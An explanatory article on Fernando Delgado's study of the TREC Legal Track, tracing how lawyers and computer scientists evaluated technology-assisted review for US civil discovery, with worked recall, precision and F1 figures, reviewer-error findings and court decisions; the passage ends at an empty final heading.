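# Fernando Delgado on participatory design of AI tools for legal practice

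## Document discovery and how Delgado studied its automation

Fernando Delgado is a legal technologist and information scientist who studies how people without technical training take part in designing artificial intelligence (AI). His main example comes from civil lawsuits in the United States, where each side must hand over evidence the other requests, and lawyers increasingly use software to do much of the sorting. From 2006 to 2011, lawyers and computer scientists tested such software together in the TREC Legal Track, a yearly research exercise that the US standards agency NIST hosted as part of its Text REtrieval Conference. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) reconstructed how the two professions had worked together and considered what other fields might learn from it.

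Delgado knew the trade before he studied it. He started in the discovery industry in 2005 and spent more than a decade there, as a data scientist, team lead and manager among other roles. His employer before the doctorate, according to a short biography, the Federation of American Scientists' *Fernando Delgado*, was H5, a firm that built systems for finding facts in civil litigation. He then took a PhD in information science at Cornell University, and was back in the industry before he had finished it: the biographies in Yang and Delgado (2024), *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, have him as a doctoral candidate and a company director at once. The company was Lighthouse, a discovery business that had bought H5 in August 2021, as Lighthouse (2021) announced. Lighthouse (2024) promoted him to senior director, and his title is now Executive Director of AI Solutions, according to Chambers'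 *Fernando Delgado*, a 2026 entry in a directory of legal professionals. (The directory's own editorial note has "AI and analytics", the wording that Lighthouse (2025) used.)

His co-authors came from outside the discovery business. Solon Barocas works on fairness and accountability in machine learning at Microsoft's New York laboratory, according to Microsoft Research's *Solon Barocas*. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell, studies how institutions use digital technology to enforce rules, according to Data & Society's *Karen Levy*.

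### Discovery and the missing document

Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may obtain material relevant to any claim or defence, as long as it is not legally privileged and the effort is proportionate to the case.

Suppose shareholders sue an energy company and request all documents about how it valued certain contracts. An email in which an accountant doubts the figures is responsive, meaning that it falls within the request, and the company must produce it. An email asking the company's lawyer for advice on the same figures also falls within the request, but the company may withhold it as privileged and list it, with a reason, in a privilege log. Lawyers often use "relevant" and "responsive" interchangeably, but *Vetting and Validation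 of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) uses "relevant" for any document that bears on the subject and "responsive" for one that a party has to produce on request unless some protection applies.

The party that holds the documents also searches them. Its opponent sees only what that party hands over, so a document that the search misses may never enter the case. That can decide the outcome, since most civil cases are effectively settled during discovery, long before any trial. Delgado and his co-authors give the example of Enron, the energy firm that shareholders accused in 2002 of false statements and deceptive accounting. Internal documents and emails that surfaced in discovery confirmed the accusation, and the shareholders' case would have been much weaker without them. The firm's directors, together with banks, auditors and law firms, contributed to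 a settlement fund of $7.2 billion.

For decades lawyers, or reviewers they hired, met the duty by reading each document and marking it responsive or not. Once companies held millions of emails, this became impossible for large cases. Lawyers began running keyword searches first and reading only the hits, which meant they never read documents that used other words.

### Technology-assisted review

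Technology-assisted review, or TAR, is the use of software to sort documents into responsive and non-responsive. *TAR 1 Reference Model* (2024) reprints a definition from a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack. Under that definition, experts first judge a small set of documents, and a computer system then extrapolates their judgments to the rest.

Most versions of technology-assisted review (TAR) rely on supervised machine learning. A lawyer who knows the case marks a sample of documents. An algorithm looks for combinations of features, such as words, phrases, punctuation and metadata, that separate the responsive documents from the others, then classifies or ranks the documents that no lawyer has read. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, distinguishes two workflows. In "TAR 1.0", experts train the model once on a sample, then apply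 it to the remaining documents. In "TAR 2.0", the software keeps sending reviewers the documents it ranks as most likely relevant and learns from each new decision. In an older alternative to machine learning, specialists write explicit rules that imitate an expert's decisions. H5, Delgado's former firm, used this approach.

Courts adopted the method quickly. Delgado's *Sociotechnical Design in Legal Algorithmic Decision-Making* dates its introduction to 2008, when a handful of litigators encountered it in the Legal Track. In 2012 a federal magistrate judge gave it its first formal court approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and by 2015 an influential group of judges was recommending it for cases with very large document collections. Delgado's research starts from the question of why the method spread so fast in a profession that has tended to keep outside expertise out of its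 procedures and had good reason to fear software that might overlook evidence.

### Recall, precision and F1

To trust such software, lawyers needed to measure how well it worked. The Legal Track used two measures from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with search. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant.

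In an invented case, 1,000 relevant documents exist. A search returns 1,200 documents, and 800 of them are relevant. Recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, so the search has missed 200 documents of evidence that the other side was entitled to. Precision is 800 out of 1,200, or about 67%, so reviewers are paid to read 400 irrelevant documents.

The two usually pull against each other. A broader search catches more of the relevant documents and more rubbish with them. F1 combines both in a single score with equal weight, as their harmonic mean:

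F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, this gives about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a team can't win by neglecting one of them. If the collection held 100,000 documents, a team could reach 100% recall by returning all of them, but its precision would be 1%. An ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5, while F1 would be about 0.02.

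Reviewers can easily check precision by reading what the search returned. Recall is harder to check because it depends on the total number of relevant documents, which nobody knows. Guruli describes a common remedy called an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, estimate how many relevant ones the search missed, and calculate recall from that estimate.

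Lawyers who skip this step can badly overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a San Francisco Bay Area train accident on 51 topics. The searchers refined their queries until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant material, but on average they had found 20%. Precision was 79%, meaning most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they could not tell from those documents how much they had missed.

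Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keywords catch 70% of the responsive documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the final recall is 49%. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which stage it describes.

### Participatory design

Delgado and his co-authors interpret the history of these tests using participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will use or be affected by a technology share in deciding what it does. It has roots in Scandinavian projects on workplace technology that would change employees' working conditions and skills. Its early advocates held that designers who model a workplace from a distance capture an idealised version of the job and miss the unspoken knowledge that workers bring to it. They instead built prototypes with the workers, since people with no training in computing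 can find fault with a mock-up but usually not with a technical specification.

Practitioners in this tradition warn that designers can involve users and still learn nothing from them, if the two groups don't share a language or the users have no say in decisions. Delgado and colleagues quote Michael Muller and A. Druin on this point: "You can't just add users and stir." Some researchers also use participatory techniques to make users comfortable with a system whose design is already largely settled, rather than to share decisions with them. The word "participation" covers all of this, and Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, later found enormous variation in what AI designers mean by it.

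### The 2022 study

Delgado, Barocas and Levy set out to explain what they call a "rare case of robust design collaboration". They asked why participatory approaches took hold in the Legal Track, how its organisers put them into practice, and how far these methods helped lawyers and computer scientists settle their respective concerns.

They worked mainly from the archive. For all six years, they read and coded 76 official documents: the coordinators' instructions to teams, the coordinators' final reports, legal experts' memos looking back on a round, and the teams' research papers. They also used 26 other publications that discussed the track in depth, for a total of 102. In June and July 2021, they interviewed seven coordinators for about an hour each. These were most of the people who had ever held that role, including everyone who had held it in at least two rounds.

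The study has three main findings. Lawyers, more than computer scientists, drove the goals of the evaluation, although it took place at a computing research venue. A senior litigator, known as the Topic Authority, acted as each technical team's client in an extended role-play, which narrowed the gap in knowledge between the two professions. The organisers refused to simplify the task to suit the software; they kept revising the data, the mock lawsuits and the scoring so that the exercise came closer to real litigation.

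The study's account of who did what, and of the reasons people gave at the time, is well supported. The official documents are in a public repository, and many of them date from the events themselves. Its causal claims are weaker. The authors chose the Legal Track because the collaboration had gone well, and they did not compare it with one that failed. A single case also cannot separate the effect of the role-play from that of other conditions the authors say may have mattered as much: litigators and computer scientists had similar professional standing, the law already had rules for what a proper document review looks like, and many organisations gave time and money for years.

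The choice of interviewees also matters, because all seven had helped to run the exercise and were looking back, ten years or more later, on something that had come to be seen as a success. The technical teams and the Topic Authorities gave their views in their own papers and memos, some of them quite critical. The first-pass reviewers (the law students, volunteers and professionals who made the initial relevance judgments) wrote none of the four kinds of official document.

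Nobody in the Legal Track spoke of "participatory design". The participants called their work evaluation, and their field information retrieval more often than AI. Delgado and his co-authors acknowledge that they applied the participatory design label afterwards, and it fits much of what they describe. But the case does not test participatory design as a deliberate method, because the organisers were solving a practical problem and arrived at something similar.

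According to a disclosure in the paper, Delgado played a marginal part in his firm's team in the 2008 and 2009 rounds and had no role on the organising committee. The firm, H5, had a stake in how people remember the track. Grossman and Cormack, who hold trademarks on their own machine-learning method, count H5's rule-based approach as one of only two that clearly beat manual review there. Delgado's years in the industry probably helped him read the archive, but they also give readers reason to check his favourable judgments against it.

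The authors expressly decline to appraise present-day TAR, which they say would need other data and methods. Delgado was less cautious in *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute with the same title as the paper, where he wrote of a design that "withstood the test of time". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), generative AI tools are now in regular use for document review, and TAR is no longer the state of the art. The newer tools are still evaluated by recall and precision, as TAR was. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), which compared one such tool with human reviewers, the tool reached 89% recall and 85% precision.

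Courts have so far treated generative AI tools as a form of TAR. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) report in *Old Rules, New Tools* that a federal court in California applied the principles for TAR to a generative AI review in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on June 30, 2026. The plaintiffs wanted detailed measurements that opponents often seek in such cases, such as error rates and elusion estimates. The court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. Davies and colleagues advise parties who want such figures to negotiate for them before discovery begins.

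## How lawyers set the task and guided the technical teams

The Legal Track began with a lawsuit over tobacco. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, a racketeering case that the Justice Department filed in 1999, the government received a document request of 1,726 paragraphs. The National Archives, which held some 20 million White House emails, had to search them for anything responsive. A keyword search picked out about 200,000 messages, and 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading them one by one. That left no time even to sample the other 19.8 million, so nobody knew how much evidence the keywords had missed. (Accounts of the numbers differ. Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, put the emails searched at 18 million, out of 32 million subject to discovery.)

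Jason Baron, the Archives' director of litigation, concluded that keyword searches followed by manual reading could not cope with collections of this size. Baron (2007) recalled in *The TREC Legal Track* that the agency could not have read even 1% of a collection ten times larger with its resources. He also found little research on which search methods worked better for lawyers. He worried most about the relevant documents that keywords miss, which he later called "dark matter".

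In late 2004 Baron took the problem to Ellen Voorhees, the computer scientist who ran the Text REtrieval Conference at NIST, and at about the same time to Douglas Oard, a search researcher at the University of Maryland. He also got support from the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal think tank whose members could supply volunteers. Baron and Oard submitted a proposal in autumn 2005, and the first round ran in 2006.

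Delgado and colleagues stress that Baron, a lawyer, went looking for computer scientists, whereas computer scientists often go looking for fields in which to apply their methods. The computer scientists he found promised no solution, and they often had to temper lawyers' enthusiasm for what vendors were selling as "concept search". Baron's own account supports this order of events. It also shows that he was trying to solve a problem for his employer, a party that had to hand over documents. The later simulation also took the perspective of the party handing over documents.

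### From tobacco files to mock lawsuits

The organisers first needed documents. David Lewis, a consultant and long-standing member of the conference's steering committee, argued for a public collection of nearly seven million documents that tobacco organisations had produced in lawsuits with state attorneys general. It had the variety of a real company's files, with letters, budgets, minutes and scientific articles. But lawyers had already selected the documents for the original lawsuits, and software had extracted the text from scanned paper, often with errors. Oard and colleagues later regretted how much of the teams' attention went to these errors.

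Lawyers from the Sedona Conference then wrote five fictional complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. One accused an invented tobacco company of placing its products in films and television shows that children watched, and another accused tobacco executives of insider trading. The lawyers derived 43 document requests from the complaints. For each request, Baron and a fellow drafter played opposing counsel and negotiated a keyword search, which gave the teams a baseline to improve on. One request sought all documents about product logos at events in California. The defendant proposed to search for documents containing "product placement", "logos" and "California" together. The plaintiff countered with a much wider set of search terms, including "symbol", "mascot" and "Calif."

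In that first round, nobody had the authority to say what a request meant. The volunteers who assessed the documents had instructions to use their best judgment. One of them looked up "event" in a dictionary and decided that the California request covered speed skiing, a country music festival and an anti-smoking campaign. In a real case, a senior lawyer would have decided what the request covered. After a first attempt at an interactive exercise in 2007, the organisers redesigned it in 2008 to include a senior lawyer's role.

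### The Topic Authority

In the redesigned exercise, called the Interactive Task, each request had one Topic Authority, the litigator who would have to certify to the court that the client's response was complete. Each technical team played an outside supplier working for the Topic Authority.

The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) gave the lawyer three duties. The first was to clarify the request for the teams, which could email questions, arrange calls or submit sample documents for a ruling. The second was to guide the first-pass reviewers, whose judgments the organisers used for scoring. (Delgado and colleagues describe this as guidance to the teams, but in the guidelines it is for the reviewers.) The third was to make the final decision when a team disputed a reviewer's judgment.

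Each team therefore had to apply one lawyer's idea of relevance to the whole collection, and that idea could be partly tactical. Reading a request broadly lowers the risk that the opponent will complain of missing documents, but raises the risk of handing over damaging material that the client could arguably have held back. The guidelines let the Topic Authority weigh these risks, as lawyers do in practice. So a high score meant that the team had matched the judgment of the producing side's lawyer, which might differ from the opponent's.

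The organisers resisted simplifying the task, but the Interactive Task modelled only one stage of discovery, the review for responsive documents. Oard and colleagues wrote that a single simulation of every important aspect of discovery would probably have cost too much and been too complex to attract researchers, so they split the work into separate tasks.

### The 2009 round

In 2009 the lawyers wrote a new lawsuit, the TREC Legal Track's *Complaint J* (2009), a securities fraud class action on behalf of people who had bought shares in the fictional "Volteron Corp." between June 1999 and December 2001. According to Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (2009), the organisers built a new document collection from the mailboxes of about 150 Enron employees, with 569,034 distinct messages and 278,757 attachments. Most researchers used an existing Enron collection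 without attachments, but participants in the track considered these essential to a realistic exercise.

Seven document requests accompanied the complaint. They covered subjects such as financial forecasts, energy schedules, contacts with stock analysts and, in one case, fantasy football and gambling. Request 204 was for any message about keeping, altering, deleting or shredding paper or electronic documents. An order to shred files before an investigation would clearly qualify, but the request, read literally, also covered routine notices about how long the company stored old email. To find out whether to include these notices, a team had to ask the Topic Authority for that request, Maura Grossman, then at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The three teams that attempted Request 204 returned 12,748, 3,741 and 2,919 messages, and only 463 messages appeared in all three sets.

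Eleven teams took part, eight from businesses and three from universities. They submitted 24 runs, each a complete sorting of the collection for one request. A team could have up to ten hours of the Topic Authority's time for each request it took on. The organisers raised the limit to 14 hours for request 205, on energy schedules, because teams had struggled to get the information they needed.

### Unused hours and crossed purposes

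In 20 of the 24 runs, the teams used less than half of that time, and in two they used none. The seven lawyers described their surprise at this in a joint memo, which the TREC Legal Track posted in July 2010. Some of them suggested a compulsory minimum.

The lawyers also criticized the conversations that did take place. Some teams did not know how to frame questions to reveal the limits of a request. They came away with a black-and-white idea of relevance, often late in the process, and did not ask about borderline cases. Few teams knew the emails well or had done any research beyond reading the complaint and the requests. The lawyers found it easier to rule on a particular document than on a category in the abstract, especially if they had time to think about it first. They preferred the telephone to email because a team could follow their reasoning and respond to it.

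The organisers had tried to prevent some of this by adding an introductory call of about an hour for each request, in response to suggestions from the 2008 lawyers. The calls were optional and counted against the ten hours, and many teams showed little or no interest in them. The time limit can hardly have been the reason, since the teams left so much of the ten hours unused.

A likelier reason is that the lawyers and the technical teams had different goals. The lawyers expected each team to behave like a commercial supplier and find everything the request covered. Some teams wanted to learn what a single technique could contribute, and knew the technique alone would not meet a lawyer's obligations. Those teams had less reason to spend ten hours on the telephone with a litigator.

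The lawyers saw little of how the teams worked. They wanted to better understand how each team identified relevant documents, and wondered whether the teams were using more advanced search methods. They doubted they could have described the process accurately if an opponent or a court had demanded it, which is a serious gap for someone playing the lawyer who certifies the result.

It also weakens Delgado and colleagues' claim that litigators learned what the software could and could not do while computer scientists learned how lawyers establish facts. The rules of the exercise did much more to help the computer scientists learn. They allowed a team ten hours to question the lawyer but made no similar provision for the lawyer to question the team. The organisers also accepted that companies, which made up most of the teams, might want to keep parts of their process confidential.

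All seven lawyers called the round a valuable professional experience that had given them insight into search and document review. Judging by the memo, they learned from that single round how hard the search problem was, but not much about how any particular system handled it. Grossman's case shows that a lawyer can learn more over several years of involvement. The TREC Legal Track archive lists her as a coordinator in 2010 and 2011, alongside the computer scientist Gordon Cormack, with whom she went on to publish.

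### More time or better questions

Delgado and colleagues report a consensus among coordinators, lawyers and teams that the more time a team spent with its Topic Authority, the better. Many teams valued the contact. Introductory meetings corrected their first impressions of a request, and in 2010 teams from the universities of Waterloo and Buffalo attributed their low recall partly to consulting too little. But the 2009 lawyers concluded, in a memo that Delgado and colleagues cite for other criticisms, that the quality of the contact mattered more than the quantity. They wrote that teams that knew how to ask good questions did considerably better, even if they spent less time asking them.

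Hedin and colleagues measured the correlation between minutes spent with the lawyer and F1 for 20 runs from the 2009 round. They left out request 206, whose scores they considered unreliable because the teams had appealed so few of the reviewers' judgments. The correlation was 0.424, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its 95% confidence interval ran from -0.022 to 0.730, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

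The results for individual requests show why the answer is so uncertain:

| Request | Team that used the most time | Best of the other teams |
|---|---|---|
| 201: prepaid commodity deals | Clearwell: 152 minutes, F1 0.299 | Waterloo: 97 minutes, F1 0.840 |
| 202: deals under an accounting standard | Clearwell: 432 minutes, F1 0.619 | Waterloo: 132 minutes, F1 0.764 |
| 203: financial forecasts | Waterloo: 85 minutes, F1 0.769 | ZL Technologies: 54 minutes, F1 0.292 |
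| 204: keeping or destroying documents | H5: 500 minutes, F1 0.801 | Cleary–Backstop: 0 minutes, F1 0.183 |
| 205: energy schedules | Equivio: 735 minutes, F1 0.614 | Clearwell: 600 minutes, F1 0.434 |
| 207: football and gambling | Waterloo: 295 minutes, F1 0.828 | Cleary–Backstop: 132 minutes, F1 0.799 |

On four of the six requests, the team that used the most of the lawyer's time also scored highest. The gap was widest on request 204, where H5 far outscored both its rivals. On the same request, however, Applied Discovery spent 105 minutes with Grossman and scored 0.123, lower than the team that never consulted her. On request 202, Clearwell used more than three times as much of the lawyer's time as Waterloo but scored lower.

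Waterloo won in both exceptions. It scored above 0.76 on all four of its requests and always used less than five hours. Excluding its runs raises the correlation for the remaining 16 to about 0.66. Dropping the best performer after seeing the results is not a fair test, but the figure is consistent with time helping most teams and Waterloo having a method that needed less of it.

Even a firm correlation would not show that the conversations caused the higher scores. A well-staffed team may both ask more questions and search better. H5 did this work for paying clients and probably knew what to ask before the exercise began. (Bruce Hedin, the overview's first author and a coordinator of the track, worked for H5, as Delgado did, but stayed out of its entry.)

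### A chatbot project in 2025

Experts who help build language models today can have similar trouble seeing how the technical work is done. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a team at a private US university for 12 weeks in summer 2025. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot that would advise academics on their teaching. The experts came mainly from the university's teaching centre, whose consultants normally give such advice in person. The study's first author joined the three developers on the team, observed their work for about 71 hours, and interviewed them and the experts.

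The developers wanted expert judgment on more conversations than the experts had time to read, so they used LLM-as-a-judge, a technique in which a separate language model grades the chatbot's answers against written criteria. To improve the criteria, they held three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts at each. The experts revised a draft of the criteria, compared the model's grades with their own opinions, and then tried the chatbot.

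The experts were asked to assess the criteria, but they often slipped into assessing the chatbot's advice. They understood the idea of a model as judge better once they saw sample grades with the model's explanations. They still made only minor edits to the criteria, because they could not change one and immediately see how the grades changed. One expert asked for this feature, to check whether the model was applying the criteria as an expert would.

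The study covers one team at one university and ended before the chatbot went into use, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. Citing a 2021 paper by Delgado and others, Szymanski and colleagues do link the problems to a common practice among developers, who ask stakeholders to criticise a system's interface without preparing them to assess the underlying model.

The Topic Authorities had an easier job in one respect, because deciding whether an email is responsive is ordinary work for a litigator. The teaching experts had to write instructions for a machine to use in making judgments, which most of them had never done. The lawyers also kept more control. In the Legal Track, a team had to submit any disputed document to the lawyer for a ruling, even if it believed it understood the lawyer's view. When the teaching experts found grading whole conversations too tedious, the developers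 took over much of the grading, confident that they now knew how the experts would apply the criteria.

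## How accuracy was defined, measured and disputed

Once the Topic Authorities had explained what their requests meant, the organisers needed scores that both lawyers and computer scientists could interpret. They matched the standard measures of information retrieval to lawyers' concerns. Many document requests ask for "all" documents of some kind, so recall measured how well a search met the duty to be complete. Precision reflected cost, because clients pay for the time reviewers spend on irrelevant documents. Delgado and colleagues report that the coordinators held from the beginning that recall should come first in discovery.

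The main score did not express that priority, because F1 gives recall and precision equal weight. On request 205, about energy schedules, Clearwell found 67% of the relevant messages and Equivio only 46%. But Clearwell's precision was 32% against Equivio's 92%, so Equivio won on F1, by 0.614 to 0.434. A lawyer who cared most about completeness might have preferred Clearwell's set and paid reviewers to weed out its 40,000 or so irrelevant messages. Information retrieval has a variant for such preferences, F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision:

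F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Clearwell scores higher by this measure, at about 0.55 to Equivio's 0.51. The choice of measure also affected what teams submitted. Waterloo, for instance, estimated how many documents would give it the best F1 and submitted that many. It would probably have submitted more if the organisers had told it to prioritise recall.

### Documents that every team missed

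To calculate recall, the organisers had to estimate how many relevant documents the whole collection held, including any that no team had found. Other tracks at the Text REtrieval Conference judged only the documents that at least one team had returned. In discovery, that would overstate every team's recall. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents, the teams together find 700, and the best team finds 600. If the judges saw only what the teams had found, they would put the best team's recall at 86% (600 out of 700), when it is actually 60% (600 out of 1,000).

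The Legal Track's organisers therefore also sampled the documents that every team had rejected. On request 204, about keeping or destroying documents, three teams picked 17,218 different messages between them and all rejected the other 551,816. The organisers sorted the messages into eight groups according to which teams, if any, had picked them. They then drew random samples totalling 1,265 messages from the seven groups picked by at least one team, and 2,710 from the group that all three had rejected.

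Each message sampled from the rejected group stood for about 200 others, so a few mistakes could change the scores a great deal. If reviewers wrongly marked five of those messages as relevant and nobody corrected the errors, the estimated total would rise by about 1,000. H5's recall on this request would drop from 76% to about 58%, even though its work was the same.

In a separate 2009 task on the tobacco documents, a few judgments also had a large effect on the estimates. Three judgments, each by a different reviewer, accounted for most of an estimated 26,404 relevant documents on one request. The estimate based on earlier judgments was 95. A keyword search's recall was 89% under the old estimate and 2% under the new one. Hedin and colleagues examined the three documents and concluded that none was relevant.

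### First-pass review and appeals

The first-pass reviewers then marked each sampled document relevant or not. For request 204, these were professional reviewers, who used written guidelines based largely on the Topic Authority's answers to the teams. The organisers sent the teams all the judgments, along with provisional scores, and invited them to appeal. A team had to explain in writing why it thought a judgment was wrong, and the Topic Authority made the final ruling. Judgments that nobody appealed stood.

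| Team on request 204 | Messages submitted | Recall | Precision | Disagreements with reviewers | Appeals | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | 2,919 | 0.762 | 0.844 | 240 | 234 | 200 |
| Cleary–Backstop | 3,741 | 0.198 | 0.169 | 400 | 104 | 83 |
| Applied Discovery | 12,748 | 0.305 | 0.077 | 1,455 | 0 | none filed |

(The organisers counted disagreements and appeals by document, with each attachment separate, and scored the submissions by message.)

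After the rulings, the organisers estimated that the collection held 3,163 messages relevant to request 204, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,456 to 3,869. H5 had found roughly 2,400 of them, along with about 450 irrelevant messages. Applied Discovery returned more than four times as many messages as H5, but fewer than 1,000 were relevant and almost 11,800 were irrelevant.

Teams won at least 70% of their appeals in every set they filed, and more than 90% in ten of the sets. Teams chose which judgments to appeal, presumably the ones they expected to win, so these figures don't show how often reviewers were wrong overall. The appeals also didn't catch every mistake, because nobody had a reason to appeal when a reviewer and all the teams made the same error.

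Hedin and colleagues found that teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements also achieved more of their possible improvement in F1, with a correlation of 0.862. They suggested that a team that understood the Topic Authority well might both search and appeal better. But appealing took work, and a team that didn't make the effort, such as Applied Discovery, may have ended up with a lower score than it deserved. The organisers considered the scores on request 206 unreliable. One team filed no appeals on that request, the other appealed only a small share of its disagreements, and the best F1 was 0.051.

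The lawyer who ruled on the appeals had also guided the teams. On request 204, Maura Grossman spent more than eight hours answering H5's questions and later decided H5's appeals after reading its arguments. Hedin and colleagues describe no step at which anyone argued for the reviewer. H5's high score therefore shows that it learned to apply Grossman's idea of relevance, and another experienced litigator might have judged relevance differently. Prism Legal's *Understanding the TREC Study and Making It More Useful* points out the assumption that the Topic Authority's judgment is the gold standard. That assumption suited the simulation, but it is harder to defend if the scores are meant to show a method's general accuracy.

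### Errors by human reviewers

The appeals revealed some odd judgements by the reviewers. On request 201, about prepaid commodity deals, one reviewer marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. Many of the documents had nothing to do with commodities but might have fitted another request, such as the one on football. The organisers suspected that this reviewer had been marking documents relevant to any of the seven requests, and threw out the whole batch.

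In their memo for the TREC Legal Track, the seven Topic Authorities described "many flagrant errors" by reviewers. Some said they had become less confident in human review, which lawyers still treated as the standard for judging every other method. The Topic Authorities had seen a skewed selection, because the teams had picked out judgments that the teams thought were wrong. Even so, the number and kind of errors made them doubt whether people could identify relevant documents consistently, and they suggested that the track study the question.

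Grossman, who had prepared the memo, took it up with Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the 2009 data to compare the first-pass reviewers with two of the teams, H5 on request 204 and Waterloo on its four requests. They scored the reviewers' original judgments against the same final rulings, then estimated from the samples how the reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection.

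| Request | Team: recall / precision | Reviewers: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| 201: prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo: 77.8% / 91.2% | Mainly law students: 75.6% / 5.0% |
| 202: deals under an accounting standard | Waterloo: 67.3% / 88.4% | Mainly law students: 79.9% / 26.7% |
| 203: financial forecasts | Waterloo: 86.5% / 69.2% | Professionals: 25.2% / 12.5% |
| 204: keeping or destroying documents | H5: 76.2% / 84.4% | Professionals: 36.9% / 25.5% |
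| 207: football and gambling | Waterloo: 76.1% / 90.7% | Professionals: 79.0% / 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

On average, the two teams' F1 was 80%, against 36% for the reviewers, and the teams' people had read only 1.9% of the documents. The differences in precision and F1 were far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and on requests 202 and 207 the reviewers found slightly more of the relevant messages. The article's evidence for the software is therefore weakest on recall, the measure that the coordinators put first. Grossman and Cormack point out that the teams were aiming for a high F1 and could have traded some precision for recall.

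The reviewers' precision of 25.5% on request 204 is less bad than it looks, because it means they would have wrongly marked only about 0.6% of the irrelevant messages as relevant. But only about 0.6% of the collection was relevant, so the wrongly marked messages would still have outnumbered the relevant ones they found. This is a weakness of having people read every message, though few clients would pay for that with 569,034 messages without first narrowing them down with keywords.

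The software-assisted review also relied heavily on human judgment. People on the Waterloo team looked at every document it submitted. They spent about 118 hours on the four requests, first searching interactively and then judging documents that a learning algorithm had ranked, spending about three seconds on each. For those requests, the article compares people who read what software had selected with people who read everything.

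Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the reviewers had missed on requests 204 and 207. They classed 65% as inarguable errors, 31% as misreadings of the Topic Authority's guidelines and 4% as debatable. One inarguable error was missing a message whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They classed the missing of an automatic full-mailbox warning, which told the user to delete unwanted items, as a misreading. Grossman's guidelines for request 204 counted such warnings as relevant, though a reviewer could reasonably have thought otherwise.

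### Critics and courts

Both authors had ties to the results they compared. Grossman had ruled on H5's appeals, and 160 of the 211 missed documents came from her request, so she was helping to classify disagreements with her own rulings. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. But some of the study's flaws worked against its conclusion. The reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams, and their mistakes counted as correct if nobody appealed them.

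The choice of teams limits the conclusion more. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven because these seemed most likely to show that TAR could beat manual review, and they knew that both had the best scores on their requests. They adjusted their significance tests for this, and the differences remained significant. This supports the paper's claim that TAR can beat manual review. Hedin and colleagues report 12 other runs on the same five requests, and only six had a higher F1 than the reviewers. On request 204, H5 easily beat the professional reviewers, but both other teams did worse than the reviewers. A lawyer buying such a service in 2011 therefore could not have assumed that it would outperform people.

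William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, soon reanalyzed the 2009 data. Durusau (2011), in *How accurate can manual review be?*, quotes him as saying that Grossman and Cormack's article inspired his paper. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who wrote about discovery, took Webber's analysis to mean that human review was better than machine review, and that machines could reach only about 65% precision and 65% recall. OrcaTec (2012), a vendor, disputed both conclusions. The 65% figure comes from earlier work by Ellen Voorhees on how often human assessors agree. She had called it a practical upper limit on measured performance, but all five runs that Grossman and Cormack chose exceeded it.

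Researchers then disputed why reviewers disagree. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Grossman and Cormack in another article attributed the inconsistencies mainly to human error, while Webber and two colleagues suggested that relevance itself is fuzzy. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, had seven groups of reviewers code the same material. All seven agreed on only 43% of the document families (emails and their attachments), and most of that agreement was on what to leave out.

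The choice of standard can affect a review's score more than the quality of the review does. Grossman and Cormack's article discusses an experiment by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, in which two teams of professionals re-reviewed documents from the Verizon and MCI merger. One team's F1 was 68% against a standard in which a senior lawyer settled the teams' disagreements, but the same work scored 28% against the documents the company had originally handed over. The first standard favoured the teams somewhat because it accepted whatever they agreed on, but neither standard was obviously correct.

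These disputes did little to limit the article's use in court. Delgado and colleagues describe it as the usual reference for litigants who needed scientific support for TAR. In *Technology-Assisted Review*, Burns (2014) counted at least eight reported decisions that had cited it, and Grossman and Cormack list an Irish High Court case in which an expert relied on it.

Judges also took up recall and precision. In 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said that if someone challenged the use of TAR before him, he would want to know what the party had done and why the results were defensible. He said he might be less interested in the science inside the vendor's "black box" than in whether it had produced responsive documents with "reasonably high recall and high precision". Peck approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore* the following year. His test let lawyers defend a tool by its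 results without explaining the algorithm. He did not say how high recall and precision had to be, or whose judgment of responsiveness should be used to calculate them.

### Generative AI and the same dispute

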